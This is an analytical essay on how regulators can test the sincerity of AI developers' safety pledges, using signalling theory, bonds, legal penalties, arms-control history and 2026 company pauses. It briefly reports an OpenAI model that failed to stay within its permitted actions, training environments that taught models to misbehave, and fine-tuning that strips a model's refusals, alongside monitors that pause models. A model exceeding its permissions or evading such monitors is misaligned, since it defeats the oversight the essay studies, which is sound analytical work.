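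The inspector general's count covers only one date, so it leaves out trials that companies had already finished late. A study by Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues includes them. Of 100 trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late, according to HCPLive. Eglovitch (2023) reports in *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* that the manufacturers faced few consequences.

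A late trial doesn't prove that the company never meant to finish it. Companies had completed half of the 54 late trials by September 2021, typically about a year after the deadline. Even a company that meant its promise has no strong reason to hurry, because it can sell the drug during the trial, an unfavourable result could end those sales, and there is little penalty for delay.

The delay matters because these trials sometimes find problems. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, reports that two approved uses of the cancer drug Tazverik ended in June 2026 after a confirmatory trial found signs of a safety problem. It also describes a December 2022 change in the law that allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or shortly afterwards. The manufacturer then has to start spending money and recruiting patients while it still needs something from the regulator.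 It could still delay the trial later, and the FDA has to choose to use the power.

Similarly, if Larkfield promises to let outside observers monitor its largest training run, its regulator could require them to be in place before the run starts. Suppose 90% of sincere developers would agree to this, and 60% of insincere ones would too, in order to be allowed to train. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the regulator's confidence would rise only from 80% to 86%. But the observers would be there even if Larkfield were insincere, which is probably worth more to the regulator than the extra six points.

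### Attacking a model before releasing it

Before OpenAI took the irreversible step of publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Other developers had mostly checked whether their open-weight models refused dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train those refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, imitating a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars.

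The altered model almost never refused a dangerous request. In biology it improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity it hardly improved. Overall it scored below o3, a model whose weights OpenAI had not made public and which it had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. Other open-weight models already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well, on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public, and they say their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

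They also explain why the real worst case could be higher. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might put back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They didn't give rival models the same treatment, so those models may be more dangerous than the comparison suggests. They warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a big step.

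According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), three outside reviewers, including METR, made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent. Its own Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the altered model had not reached the High threshold.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its urgent ones. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated what models could do. But OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

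METR also asked what result would have put the model over the threshold. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the thresholds stayed the same after the results came in. METR suggests that developers share their thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

This kind of test gives more direct evidence about a safety claim than about an intention. OpenAI's researchers tried to show that the model could be made dangerous, and their failure is evidence that it couldn't easily be. But the result suited OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, so the company never had to choose between its safety policy and its plans. We still don't know what it would have done after a bad result. That may not matter much to someone worried only about this release, because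 the developer's intentions wouldn't make a harmless model dangerous.

The evidence could weaken with time, since attackers can apply new methods to old copies. Tse and colleagues call such tests necessary before any open-weight release, and want them to cover other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that assessing the worst case requires malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate that case rigorously. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported a malicious fine-tuning test before release.

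The table shows how Larkfield might fare in each test, with the regulator 80% confident of its sincerity beforehand.

| Test | What happens | Confidence in sincerity afterwards | What the regulator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising stakes | Larkfield keeps its word at 40, 48 and 56, knowing that 500 comes next | 80% | What it will do at 500 |
| Drill | It halts a run for two days on an unannounced order | 80% | Whether it would accept a halt with no end date |
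| Decoy | It halts after a false danger sign that half of insincere developers would see through | 89% | Whether it saw through the decoy |
| Early start | It lets observers in before the run begins | 86% | Whether it will act on what they find |
| Attack before release | Experts try to make its model dangerous and fail | 80% | What it would have done if they had succeeded |

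## Reading costly signals

None of those tests showed what Larkfield would do at 500. If Larkfield is sincere, it may want to settle the matter as much as the regulator does, and it can volunteer evidence by sending a costly signal, an act that an insincere developer would lose too much by imitating. Promisors can make many kinds of large sacrifice, but most are weaker evidence of sincerity than their size suggests.

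### Why the insincere must pay more

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how an expensive act can be informative even if it has no other use. In its main example, less able workers produce output worth 1 to an employer and abler workers produce output worth 2. Schooling doesn't make either group more productive, but each unit costs a less able worker 1 and an abler worker only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Meeting that standard raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs an abler worker 0.75, so abler workers get the schooling, but it costs a less able worker 1.5, so less able workers don't. Employers are therefore right about both groups. Any standard between 1 and 2 units would separate the groups, since everyone would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

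Spence's two groups want the extra pay equally. With a dangerous promise, the insincere usually want to be believed more. Suppose being believed is worth 30 to a sincere Larkfield, which would get more customers and lighter supervision. An insincere Larkfield would get the same 30, plus 70 from a better chance to break its pledge unnoticed, making 100. A signal separates the two only if

cost to a sincere Larkfield < 30, and cost to an insincere Larkfield > 100

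A signal cannot meet both conditions if it costs a sincere Larkfield the same amount as an insincere one. Suppose Larkfield gave money to a safety charity. If a gift of 20 were enough to win the regulator's trust, both a sincere and an insincere Larkfield would give it. If a gift of 50 were needed, only an insincere Larkfield would give it, so a regulator that had worked this out would treat the gift as a bad sign. If a gift of 110 were needed, neither would give it.

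A signal separates a sincere Larkfield from an insincere one if the sincere one loses 10 by sending it and the insincere one loses 120. Giving up the means of breach can be such a signal. Suppose Larkfield let an outside body lock its computers so that no run could continue past the danger sign. Any developer would lose 10 through delays. An insincere Larkfield would also lose its planned breach, which is worth 110 to it if the regulator trusts it and 40 if the regulator is watching closely. Its total loss of 120 would exceed the extra 70 it hoped to gain by being believed, so it would refuse the lock.

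If close watching would stop the breach completely, an insincere Larkfield would gain nothing by refusing the lock, so it would accept it for the sake of the ordinary 30. The regulator would then learn nothing about Larkfield's sincerity, but it would hardly need to, because Larkfield could no longer break the pledge.

Real developers miscalculate, so the separation is never perfect. If 90% of sincere developers and 10% of insincere ones accepted the lock, Larkfield's acceptance would raise the regulator's confidence from 80% to 97%, while a refusal would lower it to 31%.

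The more an insincere Larkfield would gain from being believed, the more a signal must cost it to deter a bluff. If it valued being believed at 500, it would accept a cost of 120. Making the lock more restrictive may not help, because that would also raise the cost to a sincere Larkfield, which would bear at most 30. If the lock always cost an insincere Larkfield 12 times as much as a sincere one, the insincere one would face a cost of at most 360, so no lock of this kind could separate the two when being believed is worth 500.

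It may also be hard to find a means of breach that a sincere developer could give up. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that AI is a general-purpose technology. The computers that could train a dangerous model also do a company's ordinary work, and proving that they do nothing else may mean revealing trade secrets or weakening security. Brundage also warns that some companies and governments may find the loss of flexibility unacceptable. They could refuse even if they were sincere.

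### Four kinds of cost

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. The first is a sunk cost, which the promisor incurs immediately and can't recover, whatever it does later. The second is tying hands, where the promisor arranges to face a cost later only if it breaks its promise.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that these definitions combine two questions: when the promisor bears the cost, and whether the amount depends on what it does later. Separating the questions gives two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whether or not the promisor keeps its word, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs fall due now, but the promisor recovers some or all of them by doing what it said. Quek's example is a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters, which reduce its losses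 only if it fights.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the promisor pays | Does keeping the promise reduce it? | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | A public commitment to test models |
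| Instalment | Later, often in stages | No | Keeping accounts of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, in part or in full | Investing in models that people can interpret |

An example's label doesn't show whether it would distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if someone would notice a breach and penalize the company for it. Interpretable models are easier to improve as well as inspect, so an insincere developer might recover its investment in them as readily as a sincere one. The report also counts Anthropic's early decision to hold back its Claude model, until another company had released something comparable, as an instalment cost. Anthropic could never recover the lost sales, but an insincere company would have lost the same sales. The delay would distinguish a sincere company from an insincere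 one only if the insincere company cared more about those sales or less about its reputation.

Most real signals mix several kinds. A state that mobilises troops spends money it won't get back, improves its chances in a war, and stakes its reputation on fighting one. Quek therefore recommends splitting a signal into its parts before judging it.

### Why reassurance is harder than threatening

Much of this theory grew out of the study of threats, and safety pledges are closer to reassurances. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, asks why the methods that make threats believable work less well for reassurances. One answer is that an honest threat can require little sacrifice. A government that really will fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on fighting, because it never expects to back down. If it buys weapons to prove its resolve, it can use them in the war.

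Peaceful signals often leave honest senders worse off too. A state that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to all the others. A leader who publicly embraces pacifism may be unable to respond to a hostile third country. Voters also enforce peaceful promises less reliably, since many would rather see their leader break a promise to a rival than look weak.

Large peaceful gestures require large sacrifices, so honest states often make small gestures, which insincere states can easily copy. A developer that halts faces the same difficulty, because its rivals gain ground whether or not it is sincere. If competition raised the cost of Larkfield's lock from 10 to 35, even a sincere Larkfield would refuse it, since being believed is worth only 30 to it. The regulator would be wrong to treat that refusal as evidence of bad faith.

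Another obstacle, according to Yoder, is that a rising power has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. American observers found China's cooperation in the early 2000s hard to interpret because it helped China avoid opposition and keep growing. A threat from a rising power doesn't have this problem, because the state will only become more willing to fight.

The other obstacle is that a gesture may have several possible motives. When China presses its claims in the South China Sea, it may want natural resources, military power, control of trade or a symbol of national identity, and some of these should worry the United States much more than others. A state that wants to reassure others will say that its unfriendly acts are about whichever issue matters least to those others. In an open dispute, it has more reason to be honest about its priorities, because it wants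 concessions on what it values most.

Yoder thinks reassurance is still possible. The receiver can sometimes change the incentives, for example by maintaining limited opposition whatever the rising state does, so that the rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly. The receiver can also withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does with its new freedom. Withdrawing resembles the substitute tests, and it is safe only if the receiver can tolerate being wrong.

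### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for the West to do the same. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union.

Western generals had long feared a surprise attack led by tanks like these. A Soviet government that was planning such an attack, or wanted to intimidate Western Europe with the threat of one, would have lost a great deal by giving them up, and more than a government that only wanted to be secure. The cuts were therefore something like the lock on Larkfield's computers, though even a sincere Soviet Union gave up some security and some of its hold over its allies.

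Andrew Kydd, who developed much of the theory of reassurance, argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that the West came to trust Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War because he took a series of costly steps. These included the 1987 treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the 1988 military cuts and the 1989 decision to let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

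Others explain the same events differently. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasise economic decline, which had made Soviet military spending very hard to sustain. If even a hostile leader would have had to make cuts, the cuts are weak evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. Some American officials suspected in early 1989 that he wanted time to rebuild, or hoped to divide the Western allies. Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that personal impressions mattered as well. Margaret Thatcher said in 1984, before Gorbachev took power, that she could do business with him.

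Economic trouble explains why Gorbachev would cut forces, but it explains less well why he would remove the units best suited to attack. It is therefore reasonable to count the speech as evidence of peaceful intentions, though not as enough evidence for the West to disarm in response. After the cuts, the Soviet Union and its allies would still have had far more tanks than NATO, and could eventually have built more. Letting Eastern Europe go was much stronger evidence, because a later Soviet leader could have reversed it only by invading. Western governments could watch the tanks leave before making large cuts of their own, so their security didn't depend on trusting the speech.

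### How people send and read signals

The theory assumes that senders choose signals by weighing their costs and that receivers work out which senders would have paid them. Quek tested both assumptions in earlier experiments (2016), in which people played a game of threats for real rewards, either online or in a laboratory at MIT. Quek gave senders either a strong or a weak reason to fight. Those with a strong reason were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to back down without the signal as with it.

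Quek then ran four survey experiments in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

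| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small sunk, hand-tying and instalment costs were no more convincing than no cost. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal may show that the sender isn't willing to bear a larger cost. A large cost helped when it was sunk or tied X's hands, but a large instalment cost didn't score significantly higher than no cost. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both levels, and Quek concludes that they can work even when small.

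That conclusion depends heavily on the first column, where the cost is 0. A cost of 0 means the same thing in all four experiments, yet the average answers range from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because the questions described it differently. In both the reducible and tied-hands versions, X ends up 10 worse off if it backs down and loses nothing if it fights, and the two versions' scores are almost identical at costs of 2 and 10. Reducible costs may therefore look more effective mainly because their zero-cost version was so unconvincing.

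The experiments measured what people believed about an invented country's threat, not whether those beliefs were correct, and they did not test promises of peace. The participants were not officials, although Quek cites a study in which a sample of political elites judged costly signals much as the public did.

Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun studied a peaceful signal in *The Price of Peace* (2020). They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. People who became more trusting after a costly Iranian signal tended to be those who had needed the least reassurance. More suspicious people found reasons to discount the same concession, so the signal polarised opinion.

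If people agreed on how much more likely a sincere promisor was than an insincere one to make a concession, seeing it would make them all more trusting. If a sincere promisor were three times as likely to make it (a likelihood ratio of 3), one regulator's confidence would rise from 80% to 92% and a more suspicious colleague's from 20% to 43%. The colleague might have a good reason to use a lower ratio, such as knowing that the promisor gave up very little. But it is easy to invent such a reason afterwards. Both can guard against this by writing down, before the promisor acts, how likely a sincere and an insincere promisor would be to take each possible step.

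### Reading the pauses of 2026

AI companies sent several costly signals in 2026. One was OpenAI's two-week pause in August, which delayed its research. But the pause came a month after the Hugging Face break-in, and even an insincere company would have wanted to prevent another break-in, which could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers.

Suppose Larkfield paused after an incident like that, and that 95% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones would do the same. The pause would raise the regulator's confidence that Larkfield is sincere only from 80% to about 83%. If Larkfield had paused before anything went wrong, as perhaps 40% of sincere developers and 5% of insincere ones would have, that confidence would have risen to 97%. A pause that an incident has all but forced may still be the right decision, but it is much weaker evidence of the company's sincerity.

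OpenAI's September pause was potentially more costly because it had no fixed end. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This pause also followed an incident, and OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are good enough. If it stayed paused for months while its rivals trained, that would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would find it increasingly hard to keep waiting.

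OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed in September. The company had already paid to train the model, so it gave up sales of a nearly finished product. Internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within what it had permission to do. Customers might not want such a model, and OpenAI could be liable for the model's actions. An insincere company might therefore have shelved it too, though perhaps not for as long.

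In August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which its models learn by trial and error. Pausing them cost the company less than halting all training would have. The pause followed incidents involving its own models, and an environment that teaches a model to misbehave also makes the product worse, so even a company with no interest in safety would want to fix that environment.

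The companies also made changes that impose a continuing burden. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems. OpenAI built monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. In Quek's terms, the lost product work and the false alarms are instalment costs. But neither change distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones very well, because better security also protects a company's own secrets and OpenAI could presumably turn its monitor off.

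Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons was more revealing. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which The Next Web reported it had never done to an American company before. A company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to give way. Still, the refusal is mainly evidence about what uses Anthropic will permit. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would halt a training run, where Yoder's warning about issues applies.

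A company may lose little by other acts that look like sacrifices. In April, Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release and limited it to about 50 vetted partners. An article carried by TPI Media Group argued that awe at the company's technology boosts its business and would make it more attractive to investors if it sold shares. If so, an insincere company might have restricted the model for the publicity. The restriction could still have been sensible, because a model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws would be useful to hackers.

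A government restriction on a company is almost no evidence of the company's intentions. In June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the United States ordered the company to restrict it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The same newsletter covers Anthropic's call for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic gave up little by making that call, and an insincere company might also have made it, since a shared slowdown would hold back its rivals too.

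### Promising restraint with powerful AI

The prize would be far larger if a state expected AI to give it a decisive advantage over the others. Patell and Guest study an American promise of restraint in this situation. In their basic model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and an adversary that can't tell which must decide whether to start a war before the United States gains the advantage.

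Suppose the United States would lose 30 in the war, and an aggressive United States would gain 70 by exploiting its advantage. Being believed is then worth 30 to a restrained United States, which avoids the war, and 100 to an aggressive one, which avoids the war and gains the 70. These figures are the same as Larkfield's, and so is the result. No sunk or instalment cost can separate the two types, because any cost high enough to deter the aggressive type would be far more than the restrained type would accept.

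Tying hands works differently, by penalizing a broken promise. If the penalty were certain and greater than 70, even an aggressive United States would keep its promise. The promise would be credible, so the adversary would have no need to start a war, even though it still wouldn't know whether the promise was sincere. In the basic model, tying hands never reveals which type a state is, because an aggressive state can make the same promise and decide later whether to break it. It would refuse to make the promise only if it preferred an immediate war to leaving its advantage unused.

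Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be large enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might no longer care what other states thought. The evidence on voters is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, but Patell and Guest cite one which found that fear of losing reputation could make assurances credible.

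A change of leadership makes things worse. If p is the chance that a restrained United States turns aggressive, c is what the war would cost the adversary and V is what it would lose if the United States exploited its advantage, the adversary should hold off only if

p ≤ c / V

If the adversary would lose 30 by fighting the war and 3,000 by being defeated later, even a 2% chance of a change would be too great a risk.

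Patell and Guest therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it extremely difficult or impossible to exploit the advantage. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the dangerous capabilities or refused to use them. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Adversaries would also have to rule out secret data centres and be sure that a harmless system wouldn't help invent a weapon or build a less restrained successor.

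Their more modest, nearer-term proposals are for the United States to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with records of restraint, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and first strikes. Oversight laws would need careful drafting. For example, a 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, so a quick attack by AI weapons might not qualify.

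More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The chips could stay there indefinitely and remain useful, unlike money in escrow, which is eventually returned. But an aggressive United States might take them back by force, or AI might make it so rich that losing them wouldn't matter. The United States could also adopt weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. These would have to make up most of its arsenal, and each side would have a reason to look for ways to fool them. Finally, it could install a mechanism that automatically disables important American systems if the United States strikes first, but this could do great damage if triggered by mistake.

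Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. They think credible restraint would be difficult if an adversary were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it, though perhaps possible with technical breakthroughs and a great deal of political effort. They are more hopeful about an adversary that doubts both the advantage and the desire to use it.

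Measures that only partly reassure an adversary can still prevent a war. Suppose an adversary would start a war if it saw more than a 1% chance of the United States gaining and exploiting a decisive advantage. If it thinks the United States has a 20% chance of gaining that advantage and a 10% chance of then exploiting it, the combined risk is 2%. Measures that halved the second figure would lower the risk to 1%, just enough to prevent the war. If the adversary were instead certain that the United States would gain the advantage and 90% sure that it would exploit it, halving the second figure would still leave a risk of 45%, far above the 1% threshold.

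The measures could also alarm the adversary, which might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the United States expected to have such weapons soon. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk, because the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. But if the adversary raised its estimate of the chance of such an advantage from 20% to 40%, the combined risk would be back at 2%.

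## Reputation, money and legal penalties as bonds

A relying party that can't find out what a promisor intends may still be able to change what the promisor would lose by breaking the promise. If Larkfield would lose more from a breach than it gained, the regulator could rely on the pledge even if Larkfield had never meant it. Whatever Larkfield would lose acts as a bond, whether it is money held in an account, money paid as a fine or the company's reputation.

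### Reputation as a bond

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Klein and Leffler asked when a company will keep a promise that no court can enforce. In their model, buyers can judge a product's quality only after paying for it, and managers care only about money. If a seller cheats, every buyer hears about it and stops buying from that seller.

The threat of losing customers is not enough by itself to keep sellers honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price only just covers the cost of making a good product, so an honest seller has no extra profit to lose when its customers leave. It could make more money by selling one batch of cheap goods at the high price. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality. Sellers keep their word only if buyers pay a premium and the future premiums are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

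Suppose being trusted earns Larkfield an extra 10 a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5%, the present value of that income, V, is 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200. If Larkfield were certain to be caught, it would keep its promise whenever a breach would gain it less than 200. If it discounted the future at 10% a year, V would be only 100.

A price war between AI developers could therefore weaken their safety promises without changing anyone's intentions, because lower profits would leave them less to lose. Outsiders also have trouble telling how much a company's reputation is worth to it. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, object that Klein and Leffler's buyers must know firms' production costs. Customers usually can't demand a developer's accounts, though a regulator can. Even a valuable reputation stops working as a bond once the promisor no longer expects to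 need it.

### Giving a hostage

A promisor whose reputation isn't worth enough to secure a promise can put something else at risk, as a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how hostages support exchange, especially where one side has to make a specialised investment that it can't reverse. For example, a supplier might hesitate to build a production line that suits only one customer. If the customer pays for some of the equipment and would lose that money by leaving, the supplier has more reason to go ahead.

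A hostage can reassure someone even if it is worth nothing to them. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, repeats the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that both have something to hide. Raub also describes an employee who buys a house near work. Moving again would be expensive, so the employer can more safely pay for training.

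The house gives the employee a reason to stay, but the employer gets nothing if the employee leaves anyway. A contract requiring the employee to repay training costs on leaving would give the same reason to stay and also compensate the employer. But someone who profits from a forfeited bond has a reason to declare a breach. If Larkfield's forfeited bond would go into the regulator's budget, Larkfield might reasonably want someone else to judge whether it had broken its pledge.

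### How large the bond must be

A breach would gain Larkfield g and, with probability d, cost it both V and its bond B. A company that cares only about its average gain will keep the pledge if

d × (V + B) ≥ g

Dividing by d and subtracting V gives the smallest bond that deters a breach:

B ≥ g / d − V

If g is 500, V is 200 and d is one half, B must be at least 500 ÷ 0.5 − 200, or 800. That is more than the gain from the breach, because Larkfield expects to get away with it half the time. If the regulator could collect only half of the bond, perhaps because legal fees or other creditors would take the rest, the bond would have to be 1,600.

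| Detection chance | Smallest bond if all of it is collectable | Smallest bond if half of it is collectable |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 600 |
| 80% | 425 | 850 |
| 50% | 800 | 1,600 |
| 25% | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 10% | 4,800 | 9,600 |

Money spent on detecting breaches can therefore do more than a larger penalty. A larger penalty also gives Larkfield more reason to hide a breach. Suppose the regulator doubled a fully collectable bond from 800 to 1,600, and Larkfield then hid its training runs so well that the chance of detection, d, fell from one half to one quarter. Its expected loss from a breach would fall from 500 to 450, which would make the breach worthwhile.

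All this assumes that the regulator knows g, which it probably doesn't. Larkfield itself may not know what a breach would be worth until it sees what the model can do.

### What accepting a bond reveals

Raub, following Williamson, separates two effects of a hostage. It can give the promisor a reason to keep the promise, and the promisor's willingness to give it can reveal what kind of promisor it is. A bond may provide that reason without revealing the kind of promisor.

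Suppose Larkfield can choose whether to post the bond of 800. As with the costly signals, being believed is worth 30 to it in ordinary business, and tying up the money for a year costs it 24. A sincere Larkfield comes out 6 ahead, so it posts the bond. An insincere one could refuse and still break its pledge, for an average gain of 500 − 0.5 × 200, or 400. It would much rather do that than post a bond that makes the breach pointless, so posting the bond is strong evidence of sincerity.

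If every developer must post the bond before training a large model, Larkfield will post it even if it is insincere, and will then keep its pledge to avoid losing the money. The regulator is still only 80% confident that Larkfield is sincere, but this is the better of the two arrangements for someone who mainly wants to prevent the harm.

Sincere promisors may also refuse to post a bond. In Raub's simplest model, a promisor would willingly post a hostage of any value because it would be sure of getting it back. Raub finds this implausible, partly because posting a hostage has costs and things can go wrong through nobody's fault. If a sincere Larkfield saw a 2% chance of wrongly losing the 800 to a faulty test, that risk would add 16 to the expected cost of the voluntary bond, bringing it to 40. Larkfield would gain only 30 from being believed, so it would refuse.

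### When a successful breach removes the punishment

A fine works only if the promisor can still be made to pay it. The most dangerous breaches may be the ones that put the promisor beyond the reach of courts, customers and regulators. In Larkfield's case, suppose that in four out of five detected breaches, the new model would already have made the company too powerful to punish. If the penalty is a fine that Larkfield pays afterwards, the condition becomes

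0.5 × 0.2 × (200 + B) ≥ 500

The fine would have to be at least 4,800. But suppose someone Larkfield can't control already holds the money and forfeits it as soon as a breach is discovered. Larkfield would then lose the bond after every detected breach, although it would still lose the value of its reputation in only one case out of five:

0.5 × (0.2 × 200 + B) ≥ 500

A bond of 960 would now be enough. The promisor therefore has to hand over the assets beforehand, to a holder it couldn't overrule or rob after a successful breach. A bank in the same country might be a suitable holder for a company's bond, but hardly for that of the country's government.

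Even when its holder is safe, a bond doesn't secure a promise if the promisor stops caring about what it has handed over. A dominant United States, for example, might stop caring about chips it kept abroad as a bond.

### Promisors that can't pay

Companies can avoid part of a legal penalty by not having enough money to pay it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that liability gives people too little reason to be careful when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a company with assets of 100 runs a 10% risk of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, but the company's expected loss is only 10, so it wouldn't spend 20 on a precaution that removed the whole risk. It may also take up an activity that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

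Larkfield might face a fine of 800 but have only 300 left to pay it with after a breach ruined its reputation. Its expected loss would then be 0.5 × (200 + 300), or 250, and it would break the pledge for a gain of 500. Raising the fine to 8,000 would make no difference, because Larkfield could still pay only 300.

Governments have tried to solve this problem by collecting bonds in advance. Companies that drill for oil and gas on American federal land must post a bond with the Bureau of Land Management, which can use it to plug the wells and restore the land if the company doesn't. GAO reported in 2019 that these bonds averaged $2,122 per well in 2018. Cleaning up a well cost about $20,000 in a low-cost case and $145,000 in a high-cost one, so the average bond covered between 1% and 11% of the cost. If an operator went bankrupt, taxpayers might have to pay the rest.

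Most of the bonds that oil and gas companies posted to cover the cleanup of wells on federal land were at the legal minimum, which the government hadn't adjusted for inflation since the 1950s and 1960s. A company could cover one lease for $10,000, or all its federal wells in the country for $150,000, which came to $150 a well if it had 1,000. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of a company's leases in a state, and abolished the nationwide bond. The new minimums are much higher, but a lease with ten wells would still cost $200,000 to clean up even at only $20,000 a well.

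The government could have predicted this, since clean-up costs for wells are fairly easy to estimate. A bond for an AI developer would have to cover harm that is much harder to predict. If lawmakers set the bond at a fixed sum, it could be out of date within a year or two.

### What AI laws threaten

Current AI penalties are small for the companies they target. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $55 million a day. The table compares maximum penalties with that revenue. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. The EU figure is for providers of general-purpose AI models.

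| Law | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI would take to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | 11 days |

The deterrence condition depends on what a company gains from a breach, which could be much less than its revenue. But even a small gain can exceed $1 million, SB 53's largest fine for a single violation. If releasing a model early raised OpenAI's revenue by 1%, the company would take in an extra $1 million in about two days. SB 53 addresses catastrophes that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), so the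 fine is a thousandth of that damage.

The European penalty is far larger and grows with the company, so inflation won't reduce its real value as it did with the oil-well bonds. It could still be too small if a breach gave the company a decisive lead over rivals. These laws also don't turn a company's voluntary pledge into a fixed legal duty to halt. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose what goes into it.

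Companies have a reason to promise less when they can be fined for breaking a precise commitment but face little risk from a vague one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor because a company can adopt the plan it likes and change it as needed.

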